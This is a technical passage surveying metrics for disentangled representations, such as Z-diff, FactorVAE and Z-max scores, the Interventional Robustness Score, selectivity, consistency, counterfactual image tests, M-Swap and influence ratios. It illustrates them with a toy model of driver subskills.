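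Dittadi distinguishes two properties that such tests can examine. A code is consistent if some of its dimensions stay fixed when one factor is held fixed and the others vary. It is restrictive if only some of its dimensions change when one factor changes and the others are held fixed.

### Z-diff: which factor did the pairs share?

An early test appeared in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016). It used pairs of images that differed in a single factor, and a linear classifier had to work out from the codes which factor had changed. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, reversed the design, so that the two images share one factor and differ in the rest. Their score goes by the name of the β-VAE score or, to avoid confusion with the model, Z-diff. It works like this:

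1. Choose a factor at random, such as size.
2. Draw $L$ pairs of images. Both images in a pair show the same size, but everything else varies freely.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference in each code dimension.
4. Average these differences over the $L$ pairs. The result is one list of numbers with the label "size".
5. Repeat this many times, train a linear classifier to predict the label from the list, and report its accuracy on new lists.

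If one dimension encodes only size, its average difference is zero whenever the pairs share a size, so the classifier only has to find the dimension with a zero difference. With $K$ factors, guessing gives an accuracy of $1/K$, and Carbonneau and colleagues suggest rescaling the score to account for this.

Higgins and colleagues tested the score on 737,280 drawings of simple shapes, with four factors for the classifier to choose from (horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation). The β-VAE scored 99.2 per cent, an ordinary variational autoencoder 61.6 per cent and the raw pixels 45.8 per cent. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Higgins and colleagues discarded the lower half of each model's thirty results to exclude failed training runs. The first ten principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the pixels vary most, scored a surprising 84.9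 per cent, even though Higgins and colleagues point out that such directions do not generally line up with the factors.

The score also depends on how the classifier is trained. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found that the score kept rising as they trained the classifier for longer. Each evaluation took about half an hour. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) identifies the number of pairs, $L$, as the setting that matters most.

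A more serious problem is that a code can miss one factor completely and still score 100 per cent. Kim and Mnih show a model that captures position and size but ignores rotation. When the pairs share a rotation, every dimension in use differs within each pair, and the classifier can learn to label that pattern "rotation". *NashAE* (2022) reports the extreme case of two factors and a single learned dimension. The dimension captured only one factor, but the classifier could identify both, because the dimension stayed constant when that factor was held fixed and varied when the other was.

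### Why a mixed code can score perfectly

Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not do any nonlinear disentangling itself. But it can still recognise patterns across several dimensions. Suppose three independent factors, each normally distributed with variance 1, produce this code:

$$c_1 = v_1 + v_2, \qquad c_2 = v_2 + v_3, \qquad c_3 = v_3 + v_1$$

Every factor affects two dimensions, and every dimension mixes two factors equally. If the pairs share $v_1$, then only $v_2$ can make $c_1$ differ and only $v_3$ can make $c_3$ differ, while both can make $c_2$ differ. The average differences are:

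| Factor the pairs share | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| $v_2$ | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| $v_3$ | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

No entry is close to zero, but each row has its largest entry in a different column. A linear classifier can therefore identify the shared factor by finding the largest entry. With 200 pairs, the standard error of each average is below 0.1, so the classifier will rarely be wrong.

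*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) reports an accuracy of 99.67 per cent for a related code, in which each dimension copied one of two factors at random. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) makes the general objection that the classifier can unmix the factors itself.

The score can be erratic, as the rotated driver code shows. Suppose we could pair drivers with identical steering skill or identical gaze skill. After a rotation of exactly 45 degrees, $w_1$ and $w_2$ differ by equal amounts in both kinds of pair, so the classifier can only guess and the score is 50 per cent. After a rotation of 40 degrees, pairs with the same steering skill always differ less in $w_1$ than in $w_2$, by a ratio of 0.64 to 0.77, and the ratio is reversed for pairs with the same gaze skill. The score can then reach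 100 per cent, although the code is almost as mixed as before. Its DCI disentanglement is only 0.02, with R² as the importance and the true skills as the factors.

### Z-min variance and Z-max variance

Kim and Mnih replaced the classifier with a vote. Their score, the FactorVAE score or Z-min variance, starts with a batch of images that share the same value of one factor. After encoding the batch, the researcher divides each code dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, because otherwise a dimension with a small range would always appear to vary least. The dimension with the lowest variance in the batch then gets one vote for the fixed factor.

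After many batches, let $V_{jk}$ be the number of times dimension $j$ had the lowest variance while factor $k$ was fixed. Each dimension is matched with the factor for which it has the most votes:

$$C(j) = \arg\max_k V_{jk}$$

The score is how often this rule gives the right factor. Kim and Mnih used 800 votes, each from a batch of 100 images, after dropping dimensions that the model did not use. Locatello and colleagues used batches of 64, and *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used batches of 200. The score requires no training and takes seconds to compute.

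The vote also solves the missing-factor problem. If a code captures three of four factors, no dimension stays constant when the fourth is fixed. One of the dimensions has the lowest variance by chance, so the rule wrongly predicts the factor that dimension usually captures, and the score is 75 per cent instead of 100. However, this makes the score a mix of modularity and coverage. A perfectly modular code that captures only three of ten factors scores about 30 per cent, which Sepliarskaia and colleagues count as a fault.

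Mixed codes remain a problem. In the evenly mixed code above, two dimensions tie for the lowest variance whichever factor is fixed, so the rule is right only about half the time. But a slight imbalance is enough to break the ties. Sepliarskaia and colleagues built this code from three independent, normally distributed factors:

$$c_1 = 0.5v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.5v_3$$
$$c_2 = 0.4v_1 + 0.5v_2 + 0.5v_3$$
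$$c_3 = 0.4v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.6v_3$$

Its Z-min score was a perfect 1. Fixing $v_1$ leaves the first dimension with 62 per cent of its variance and each of the others with 76 per cent, so the first dimension gets the vote even though most of its variance comes from other factors. The score depends only on which dimension varies least, not on how much it still varies.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed the reverse test, now called Z-max variance, in *Relevance Factor VAE*. It fixes every factor except one and records a vote for the dimension with the highest variance. On computer-generated faces, all five of their models scored at least 99.8 per cent on Z-min, while their Z-max scores ranged from 92.8 to 99.6 per cent. Kim and colleagues also found that Z-max agreed better than Z-min with their visual assessment of the models.

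The definition of Z-max does not support their suggestion that it measures compactness as well as modularity. If two dimensions carry identical copies of a factor, either may be selected when that factor varies, and both will be matched with the right factor. Carbonneau and colleagues got perfect Z-max scores for duplicated codes.

Z-max doesn't fix the problem of mixed codes either. When a code is a linear mixture of independent factors, fixing one factor leaves a share of each dimension's variance, and varying only that factor produces the rest. The two tests therefore pick the same dimensions if the dimensions are normalised and the batches are large enough, and the uneven code above gets a perfect score on both.

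### The Interventional Robustness Score

Selecting images that share a factor value is not always the same as intervening on that factor. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, give the example of a 3D printer that can print certain shapes only in certain colours. Shape and colour are then correlated, but repainting an object would not change its shape. In their causal model, hidden common causes (confounders) may influence several factors, and the factors together produce the observation, but no factor influences another.

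Suter and colleagues write $do(v = a)$ for setting a factor to $a$ from outside, which leaves the distribution of the other factors unchanged. Their Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) tests whether a set $L$ of code dimensions, which should capture the target factors $I$, is also affected by nuisance factors $J$:

1. Set the target factors to a value $a$ and compute the average code, $m(a)$. This is the reference.
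2. Keep the targets at $a$, set the nuisance factors to $b$, and compute the new average, $m(a,b)$.
3. Measure the distance $d$ between the two averages, and find the largest distance that any choice of $b$ produces.
4. Average these maximum distances over the values of $a$, weighting each by how often it occurs.
5. Divide by the largest distance from the overall average code, $m$, that any setting of all the factors can produce, and subtract the result from 1.

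$$\text{IRS}(L \mid I,J) = 1 - \frac{\sum_a P(v_I=a)\,\max_b\, d\big(m(a),\,m(a,b)\big)}{\max_v\, d\big(m,\,m(v)\big)}$$

An IRS of 1 means the nuisance factors never shift the code. Suter and colleagues score a single dimension for disentanglement by treating each factor in turn as the target, with all the others as nuisances, and keeping the highest IRS.

Under the causal model, we can estimate the averages from ordinary labelled data with suitable weights, without changing any objects. Suppose there are 50 cubes and 50 balls, and that 40 of the cubes but only 10 of the balls are red. The reference set for "red" is then 80 per cent cubes, although painting everything red would leave cubes at 50 per cent. To correct for this, we weight each example by the reciprocal of $N$ times the probability of its colour given its shape. With $N = 100$ examples, a red cube gets a weight of $1/(100 \times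 0.8) = 1/80$ and a red ball $1/(100 \times 0.2) = 1/20$. The 40 red cubes and the 10 red balls then each have a total weight of one half. If the factors are independent, no correction is necessary.

Taking the maximum in the third step makes this a score of worst-case robustness, whereas alignment scores measure average association. Suppose a dimension equals $-1$ for small objects and $+1$ for large ones, both equally common, but one colour in 50 adds 2 to it. Size explains 93 per cent of the variance, so the dimension would score well in an association matrix. But with size as the target and colour as the nuisance, the maximum distance is 1.96 and the denominator is 2.96, so the IRS is only 0.34. If the odd colour were one in 1,000, size would explain 99.6 per cent of the variance, but the IRS would still be about a third.

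Suter and colleagues found a comparable case in a trained model. One dimension tracked size almost linearly and ranked in the top 18 per cent by predictor importance and the top third by mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for robustness, and changes in position or rotation could shift it considerably. This was partly because several small effects added up, which a table of pairwise associations does not show.

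Scoring by the worst case can also mislead. In the colour example, treating colour as the target gives an IRS of 0.66, because changing size never moves the code by more than 1 from its reference. The disentanglement version keeps the higher value, so it would label this dimension as a colour dimension, although colour explains only 7 per cent of its variance. Fixing the target in advance is safer when the slices are named.

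### The need for matched examples

All four scores need examples with matching factor values, but some need far more of the factors to match than others. The 737,280 drawings that Higgins and colleagues used contain every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions exactly once. When size is held fixed, Z-diff and Z-min can use any of the 122,880 drawings of a given size. Z-max needs drawings that differ only in size, and there are only six of these for each combination of the other factors.

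Most datasets don't contain every combination of factors. Carbonneau and colleagues used 20,000 examples that varied in eight factors, each divided into ten bins. About 2,000 examples share a given bin on one factor, but few match on all of the other seven. Those seven have ten million possible combinations, or 500 for every example. As a result, Z-max was below 1 even for a perfect code.

The IRS has the same difficulty when all the other factors count as nuisances. Its running time is linear in the number of examples, but the number of combinations to cover grows exponentially with the number of factors. Suter and colleagues report that estimates usually work well with up to three target and three nuisance factors. When there are few examples per combination, the distances are noisy, and the largest of them will tend to be too large.

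Wider bins provide more matches, but examples in the same bin then differ slightly on the factor that is supposed to be fixed. Even a code that records the factor exactly will vary within the bin, so Carbonneau and colleagues consider the IRS unlikely to reach 1 for any code.

With 95 drivers, even three levels per subskill would be too many for Z-max. About 32 drivers would share each level of steering skill, but the other five subskills have 243 combinations of levels, more than two per driver.

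## Selectivity scores: changing one part and checking what else moves

Among 95 drivers, a researcher will rarely find two who differ in steering skill and match on everything else. But a decoder can supply such a pair. The researcher takes one driver's code, changes only the steering slice, decodes both versions and compares the two simulated laps. The general procedure is:

1. Choose a slice and change it, leaving the rest of the code alone.
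2. Decode the original code and the changed one.
3. Compute every behavioural measure on both outputs and record how far each one moved.
4. Repeat for many examples and average the sizes of the changes.
5. Compare the change in the intended measure with the changes in the others.

Doing this for every slice gives a response matrix, with a row for each slice and a column for each behavioural measure. Its entries are effects of changing the code, so unlike in an association matrix, a correlation between two slices does not by itself produce an off-target entry.

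Suppose a driver in the toy model has a steering slice of −1 and a gaze slice of 0.5, and a second driver, the donor, has slices of 1 and −0.3. Copying the donor's steering slice into the first driver's code raises the steering measure from −0.75 to 1.25 and the gaze measure from 0.3 to 0.7. The intended change is 2 and the off-target change is 0.4. The reverse swap would lower the donor's measures by the same amounts, so the researcher has to average the absolute changes to keep them from canceling out.

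### Four ways to change a slice

| Change | What the researcher does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Copies the slice from another example | Any slice can sensibly be combined with any other |
| Resampling | Draws a new slice at random | The distribution matches that of real codes |
| Offset | Adds a fixed amount | A step means the same everywhere and stays within the normal range |
| Zeroing | Sets the slice to zero | Zero stands for absence or for an ordinary value |

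A swapped slice always comes from a real driver, but swapping between two similar drivers changes very little. Adding an offset lets the researcher control the size of the change. If the slice contains several numbers, though, the researcher must also choose a direction, and increasing an expert's slice may move it beyond anything in the data.

Setting a part to zero makes sense for a sparse autoencoder, where zero means a feature is absent. In a driver's steering slice, zero could mean average skill, no skill or nothing in particular, so the average slice is a safer replacement. In *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021) usually choose the value in the dataset that differs most from the current one, to make sure the output changes noticeably.

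Whichever change the researcher makes, there is no real lap to compare the simulated one with. For example, nobody has recorded a lap by a person with one driver's steering and another's gaze, so Schrum and colleagues leave out the reconstruction error when they train on swapped codes. A selectivity score can therefore show that the right measures changed, but not that the simulated lap is realistic.

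### The share of the change that is on target

*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) proposed a selectivity formula for agents that learn by acting on their surroundings. An encoder turns what the agent observes into features $f_1,\dots,f_K$, and each feature has its own policy, a rule for choosing actions. The policy for feature $k$ should change that feature and no other. Suppose action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $\delta_j$ be the resulting change in feature $j$. The selectivity of feature $k$ is its share of the total change:

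$$\text{sel}(s,a,k) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\frac{|\delta_k|}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}|\delta_j|}\right]$$

The expectation averages over randomness in the action's outcome. Selectivity is 1 if only feature $k$ changes, and 0 if other features change but feature $k$ does not.

The paper used this formula as a training goal, alongside accurate reconstruction. In one experiment, an agent could push a small square up, down, left or right on a 12-by-12 grid. Its features learned to track the square's horizontal and vertical position, but a plain autoencoder's features did not. In a grid with two handwritten digits, training for selectivity alone recovered both coordinates of each digit. These were very favourable conditions, since every action changed just one coordinate. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) extended the idea to factors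 that don't form a fixed list, by comparing the factor an agent acted on with others it could have chosen.

One variant of the score in the 2017 paper keeps the sign of the change in the numerator, so only increases count. A coach would also want to keep the sign, because swapping in a better driver's steering slice is not a success if it makes the steering worse, even if nothing else changes.

The agent acts on the world and observes its code, whereas Schrum and colleagues change the code and observe the behaviour. They describe their Targeted Change Index (TCI) only in words, as a check on whether the changes that follow a swap are concentrated in the targeted features. They credit the idea to two later papers on causal learning, but the 2017 formula is a close relative. Replacing its features with behavioural measures gives this reconstruction:

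$$\text{TCI}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\Delta_k y_k|}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}|\Delta_k y_j|}\right], \qquad \text{TCI} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{TCI}_k$$

Here $\Delta_k y_j$ is the change in measure $j$ when slice $k$ changes. The original formula may differ in detail. Schrum and colleagues report values below 0.15 for baseball, which has three subskills, but this formula would give 0.33 to a slice that moved three measures equally.

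In the toy driver model, a unit change in the steering slice moves the steering measure by 1 and the gaze measure by 0.2, so its score is $1/1.2 = 0.83$. The gaze slice gets $1/1.5 = 0.67$, and the mean is 0.75. The rotated code, with $w_1$ standing for steering and $w_2$ for gaze, gets 0.56 and 0.62, with a mean of 0.59. This is close to 0.5, the score of a slice that moves both measures equally. With $K$ measures, such a slice gets $1/K$, so scores from studies with different numbers of measures are not comparable.

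The scores also depend on the units of each measure. If we record the steering measure in units ten times finer, every change in it becomes ten times larger. The score of the steering slice rises to $10/10.2 = 0.98$ and that of the gaze slice falls to $1/6 = 0.17$, although the driving is the same. The usual remedy is to divide each measure by its standard deviation across drivers, which gives scores of 0.82 and 0.69 in any units. But the standard deviation depends on who is in the sample. Among experts who all steer alike, a slight change in steering would count as a large one, so comparisons between models should use the same reference group.

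### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, break control down into two conditions. A slice is restrictive if changing it leaves all the other factors alone. It is consistent if its own factor stays the same when everything else in the code changes. Dittadi's versions of these conditions apply to an encoder, whereas these apply to a decoder, $g$. Let $z_I$ be the slice, $z_{\setminus I}$ the rest of the code, and $e^*$ a perfect judge that reads the true factors from an output. A prime marks a resampled part. Then the two conditions are:

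$$\text{Consistency:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_I(g(z_I,z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_I(g(z_I,z'_{\setminus I}))\big\rVert^2 = 0$$

$$\text{Restrictiveness:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_{\setminus I}(g(z_I,z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_{\setminus I}(g(z'_I,z_{\setminus I}))\big\rVert^2 = 0$$

To turn either condition into a score, divide the left-hand side by the expected squared difference between two unrelated examples and subtract the result from 1. With the behavioural measures as the factors, the toy model gives:

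| Slice | Restrictiveness | Consistency | TCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gaze | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The values mirror each other because there are only two slices. Resampling the gaze slice while holding the steering slice fixed tests both whether gaze is restrictive and whether steering is consistent. Restrictiveness corresponds to selectivity, and consistency is closer to influence. Both scores square the changes, so they penalize small side effects less than the TCI does.

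Restrictiveness does not require the intended factor to change. A slice that has no effect on the decoder's output is perfectly restrictive, whereas its TCI would be zero divided by zero. Shu and colleagues exclude useless codes by also requiring the generated data to have the same distribution as the real data. If steering varies among real drivers, some part of the code must produce that variation.

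They also prove that labelling a slice is not enough to make it selective. A model that perfectly matches data with labels for one factor must be consistent for that factor, but it need not be restrictive. Training with enough steering labels can therefore ensure that steering depends only on the steering slice, but that slice may still affect gaze. Pairs of examples that share the factor's value also guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. Pairs that differ in only one factor do guarantee restrictiveness. Consistency for every factor also guarantees it, because if each factor depends only on its own slice, no slice can affect another's factor.

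When Schrum and colleagues train the driver model on a swapped code, the loss covers only the measure for the swapped subskill, which should match the donor's. No term directly penalises off-target change. In the earlier swap, the steering measure ended at 1.25, which is 0.4 above the donor's 0.85. That difference comes from the gaze slice, which was not swapped, so the loss pushes the model to stop using the gaze slice for steering. Swapping the gaze slice likewise pushes it to stop using the steering slice for gaze. Selectivity therefore comes from training on swaps of every slice, and a subskill left out of the swaps could still change when other slices are swapped.

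Consistency and restrictiveness tend to occur together in practice. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on images of coloured 3D shapes, each with data meant to secure just one of these properties for one factor, and the two were still strongly correlated. They attribute this to built-in tendencies of the models but could not explain it further. They suspect it has led other researchers to overestimate what labels guarantee. But in a larger public collection, they found some models with high consistency and low restrictiveness for object colour, and others with the reverse. They took all these measurements on encoders, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happens when someone changes a code and decodes it.

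### Counterfactual images

Researchers who edit images ask much the same question as the coach: what would this photograph look like if the person were smiling and nothing else were different? They call the result a counterfactual image. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive three tests from the formal theory of counterfactuals:

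- Effectiveness: after the edit, a separately built judge should find the requested value of the attribute.
- Composition: setting an attribute to the value it already has should return the same image.
- Reversibility: making an edit and then undoing it should return the original image.

The tests were checked on coloured handwritten digits with two models that were useless by design. One returned every image unchanged. Its composition and reversibility were perfect, but when asked for a particular digit, it produced the right one only 10.5 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The other drew a new image from the requested attributes without using the original. It produced the right digit 97 per cent of the time, but its composition error was 19.0, compared with 6.0 for the same model when it did use the original. As *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*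 (2024) points out, a model that does nothing gets perfect scores on two of the three tests, so they have to be read together.

Useful models have a milder version of this trade-off. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles in photographs with a model that has 42 latent variables. When they kept all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the F1 score for smiling, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.85. Keeping only eight raised the F1 score to 0.93 but increased the composition error to 20.9.

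A fourth criterion, minimality, requires that an edit change only what was requested, which makes it the closest to selectivity. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the common practice of applying the effectiveness test to attributes that should have stayed the same. The results are equivalent to an off-target column of the response matrix. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) also uses Counterfactual Latent Divergence, which measures how far the edited image has moved in a latent space. The image should move clearly away from its old class, but no further than real images of the new class. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies the same measure to a text-to-image model. The measure can detect changes in unlisted attributes, but it does not identify which attributes changed.

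Work on counterfactuals also shows that some side effects are correct. In one dataset that Melistas and colleagues use, the thickness of a digit's strokes affects their brightness, so an edit to thickness should change brightness too. The minimality check in *Counterfactual Identifiability* therefore covers only attributes that the edited one does not influence. The TCI has no such exception. If better steering frees a driver to look further ahead, the TCI would penalise an accurate simulation for changing gaze as well. A researcher with good reason to expect such an effect should leave the affected measure out of the denominator.

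Reddy and colleagues propose two scores that separate the code from the decoder. Unconfoundedness is about the code. It uses the Interventional Robustness Score to assign each of $n$ factors a set of code dimensions $Z_I$, and then measures how much the sets overlap:

$$\text{UC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{I,J}\frac{|Z_I \cap Z_J|}{|Z_I \cup Z_J|}\right]$$

The sum covers every pair of factors. UC is 1 if no two factors share a dimension and 0 if all factors share the same dimensions.

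Counterfactual generativeness (CG) tests the decoder. For an image of a cone, the researcher replaces the dimensions assigned to shape, decodes, and records how much a trained classifier's probability for "cone" changes. The researcher then does the same with all the other dimensions. Let $E_I$ be the average effect of the factor's own dimensions and $E_{\setminus I}$ that of the rest:

$$\text{CG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\big|E_I - E_{\setminus I}\big|$$

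Ideally, the dimensions assigned to a factor have an effect of 1 on it and the other dimensions have an effect of 0. Both are effects on the same factor, so CG measures influence more than selectivity. Taking the absolute value is also a weakness, because a factor controlled entirely by the wrong dimensions would get a perfect score.

The results show that a code can separate the factors well and still give little control over what the decoder draws. On the simple drawings that Higgins and colleagues used, six of the eight training methods gave the factors almost entirely separate dimensions (a UC of 0.90 with one dimension per factor), but replacing those dimensions gave little control (a CG of 0.04 to 0.19). A model can also score well on robustness and still have a low CG. On a set of realistic rendered scenes, the model that Kim and Mnih proposed had an Interventional Robustness Score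 of 0.88 and a CG of 0.26. Poor image quality may explain part of this, because the models often failed to draw the small object in the foreground, and changing a code can't alter an object that the decoder doesn't draw.

### Swapping many factors at once

In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) tested six models on video, sound and time series. Older tests for video divide the code into only two parts, one for what stays the same, such as a character's appearance, and one for what changes, such as its movement. In 2-Swap, their version of this test, the researcher swaps one part between two videos and uses a classifier to check that each result combines the right appearance with the right movement.

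The multi-factor test M-Swap does the reverse of the TCI, freezing the dimensions for one factor and replacing all the other dimensions. A judge should then still find the frozen factor's original value every time, and the other factors' original values no more often than chance. A companion test, M-GSample, draws the replacements from the model instead of from another example. Repeating the test for each factor produces a square table. The diagonal shows how well each frozen factor is preserved, and the other cells show how completely the other factors change.

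The finer test, M-Swap, can detect mixing that 2-Swap misses. On short animations of game characters, the SKD model had a 2-Swap score of 0.97, so it separated appearance from movement almost perfectly. But its M-Swap score was only 0.70 when the factors were body, hair, top, bottom and movement. An improved version, SSM-SKD, had an M-Swap score of 0.94. This is a reason to test all six of the driver model's subskills rather than a coarser split, such as physical against mental ones.

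These scores need a baseline because a useless model does not get zero. One of the video datasets has six factors with three to nine possible values each, and chance accuracy averages 0.20. A model whose output keeps nothing of the original would get 0.20 for preserving the frozen factor and 1 for changing the others, which averages to 0.60. Two of the models scored exactly 0.60 on this dataset, and their DCI modularity was 0.00. For synthesised melodies, the same calculation gives about 0.64, and the best model scored 0.65.

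Barami and colleagues criticise this averaging. If every cell of the table counts equally, as their critique assumes, the problem is worse, because six factors produce 30 cells for change but only six for preservation. The useless model would score 0.87. They suggest rescaling every cell to run from 0 to 1, averaging the two kinds of cell separately, and combining the two averages with a weighted geometric mean, so that complete failure at either task gives a score of zero.

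### Unmeasured changes, unfamiliar combinations and unreliable judges

A change can lower the score only if somebody measures it. Suppose that raising the steering slice by one unit also changes braking by 0.9, but the study doesn't measure braking. The slice's TCI stays at 0.83, whereas measuring braking would lower it to $1/2.1 = 0.48$. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that their predefined measures may be incomplete or biased. Adding more measures helps, especially if researchers choose them before seeing the results. So does measuring the total change in the output, as Counterfactual Latent Divergence does for images. If a swap changes most of the lap but hardly any of the listed measures, the list leaves out something that changed.

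Swaps can also create combinations that were absent from the training data. Monteiro and colleagues measured the effect by giving each digit its own typical colour in the training images. When they used one of their models to change only the digit, the colour was off by an average of 14.2 per cent of the colour range, compared with 1.5 per cent when digit and colour were independent in training. Giving just 1 per cent of the training images a random colour reduced the error to 3.9 per cent, and also resampling the training set to make digit and colour independent reduced it to 3.1 per cent. Resampling alone reduced it only to 7.5 per cent, because it can't supply combinations that are absent from the data.

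When researchers can't collect more varied data, they can limit the test to familiar combinations. Shu and colleagues do this by drawing the new slice from the values that occur alongside the rest of the code, so their definitions still work when factors are correlated. But this makes the test narrower. If the steering and gaze slices are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the steering slice has a standard deviation of 0.6 among drivers with the same gaze slice, compared with 1 overall. The test would hardly ever combine a novice's steering with an expert's gaze, which may be the combination the coach wants to see. Reporting separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar combinations would be more informative.

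A person or a classifier also has to judge the output, and a classifier trained on the same data as the model may have learned the same false connections. Monteiro and colleagues trained a classifier on the images with typical colours. It identified digits with 90.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.2 per cent for one trained on independent colours. Resampling the training data raised this to 96.7 per cent. The ranking of the models changed only slightly.

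Barami and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, instead of classifiers trained for each dataset. On 100 videos of real faces, it agreed with human labels every time on sex but only 63 per cent of the time on shirt colour. Using it as the judge lowered the best M-Swap score on the game characters from 0.94 to 0.76. The models' ranking by an average of four scores barely changed, but one model's rank by M-Swap alone on the 3D shapes rose from last of six to third. An imperfect judge seems good enough to identify the best model, but less reliable for ordering those in the middle.

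In the driver model, the network that predicts the measures from a simulated lap trains together with the decoder, so the decoder could learn to produce laps that this network scores highly for steering even if the steering is poor. A fairer test would calculate steering smoothness directly from the simulated lap. Know-how can't be calculated this way because Schrum and colleagues measure it with a written test, so the best option for that subskill is a separate predictor trained only on real laps.

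A change can also be highly selective but too small to matter. A slice that moves its own measure by 0.01 and the other by 0.001 gets a TCI of 0.91, better than either slice in the toy model, but a coach wouldn't notice the difference in a lap. Researchers should report the size of the intended change in standard deviations beside the ratio, and check effectiveness by comparing the new value with the donor's. If the decoder has a random element, decoding the same code twice shows how much the measures vary when the code hasn't changed. Swaps between nearly identical drivers produce ratios that are mostly noise, so it also helps to average the numerator and denominator separately before dividing, which gives these swaps less weight.

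## Influence scores, and how they differ from alignment and selectivity

Even a perfectly selective steering slice gives a coach little control if steering depends mostly on the other slices. Influence scores test for this by fixing one behavioural measure and comparing how far each slice moves it:

1. Choose a measure, such as steering smoothness.
2. Change the slice that belongs to it in many drivers' codes, and average the absolute changes in the measure.
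3. Do the same with each of the other slices, one at a time.
4. Divide the average for the measure's own slice by the mean of the averages for the others.

Schrum and colleagues call their version the Relative Influence Ratio (RIR). They describe it only in words, as they do their other two scores, so this formula is a reconstruction:

$$\text{RIR}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta_j y_j|}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta_k y_j|}, \qquad \text{RIR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{RIR}_j$$

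As before, $\Delta_k y_j$ is the change in measure $j$ when slice $k$ changes. A ratio of 1 means that a measure responds to its own slice as much as it does to the other slices on average. In the toy driver model, a unit change in the steering slice moves the steering measure by 1, and a unit change in the gaze slice moves it by 0.5, so the ratio for steering is $1/0.5 = 2$. For gaze it is $1/0.2 = 5$.

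The verbal description would also fit a formula that divides by the sum of the other slices' effects instead of their mean. The two formulas give the same result with two slices, but with six, dividing by the sum gives a result one fifth as large. Schrum and colleagues measured a ratio of about 2 for their racing model. If they divided by the mean, the other five slices together move a typical measure about two and a half times as far as its own slice does. If they divided by the sum, the measure's own slice has about twice the effect of the other five combined.

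Averaging the ratios over measures can hide a failure. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, where $w_1$ stands for steering and $w_2$ for gaze, the ratio for steering is 3, better than in the original code. The ratio for gaze is only 0.67, because $w_1$ moves the gaze measure further than $w_2$ does. The mean of 1.8 looks acceptable, even though gaze depends mainly on the wrong slice.

### Rows for selectivity, columns for influence

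Selectivity and influence use the same response matrix:

| | Steering measure | Gaze measure |
|---|---|---|
| Steering slice | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gaze slice | 0.5 | 1 |

The Targeted Change Index (TCI) compares the entries in a row, and the RIR compares the entries in a column. Suppose a researcher changes the steering slice by two units and the gaze slice by one. The first row becomes 2 and 0.4. The selectivity of the steering slice is still $2/2.4 = 0.83$, because both of its effects have doubled. But the influence ratio for steering rises from 2 to 4, and the ratio for gaze falls from 5 to 2.5, even though the decoder has not changed.

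The units of the measures distort the TCI. They cancel out of the RIR because they multiply every entry in a column by the same number.

An influence score therefore requires changes of comparable size in every slice. Adding 1 to each slice does not ensure this, because the scale of a slice is arbitrary. If training had stored steering skill in numbers ten times smaller, with a decoder that multiplies them by ten, the model would predict exactly the same laps, but adding 1 to each slice would give ratios of 20 and 0.5. Swaps avoid the problem because the donor's slice is on the same scale as the one it replaces. Moving each slice by one standard deviation also works. But both methods make the score depend on which drivers are in the sample. If the drivers had nearly identical gaze skill, the gaze slice would seem to have very little influence, however strongly the decoder responds to it.

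A model can also be fairly selective overall even when no single slice controls one of the behaviours. Suppose there are six independent slices of variance 1, and each measure equals its own slice, except steering, which is the sum of all six. After dividing each measure by its standard deviation, every slice moves steering by 0.41, and the five slices other than the steering slice also move their own measures by 1. Those five each have a TCI of 0.71, and the steering slice has a TCI of 1 because it moves only steering. The mean is 0.76, far above the 0.17 of a slice that moves everything equally. But the influence ratio for steering is 1, so a coach who adjusts the steering slice changes steering no more than one who adjusts any other slice.

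### Gradients and ablation

A researcher can also measure influence with gradients, the rates at which the measures respond to very small changes in the code. The table of all these rates is the Jacobian:

$$J_{jk} = \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial z_k}$$

Standard software computes it directly from the decoder. The researcher evaluates it at each driver's code, multiplies each rate by the standard deviation of the code dimension, and averages the absolute values over drivers. For the toy model, this reproduces the response matrix because a linear decoder has the same effects at every code.

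In a nonlinear decoder, a gradient measures only the effect of small changes to one code. Suppose the steering measure levels off at both ends of the skill range, following $y = \tanh(z)$. For an expert whose slice is $z = 2$, the gradient is 0.07, so the slice seems hardly to matter. But replacing it with a novice's slice of $-2$ would lower the measure by 1.93, almost its entire range.

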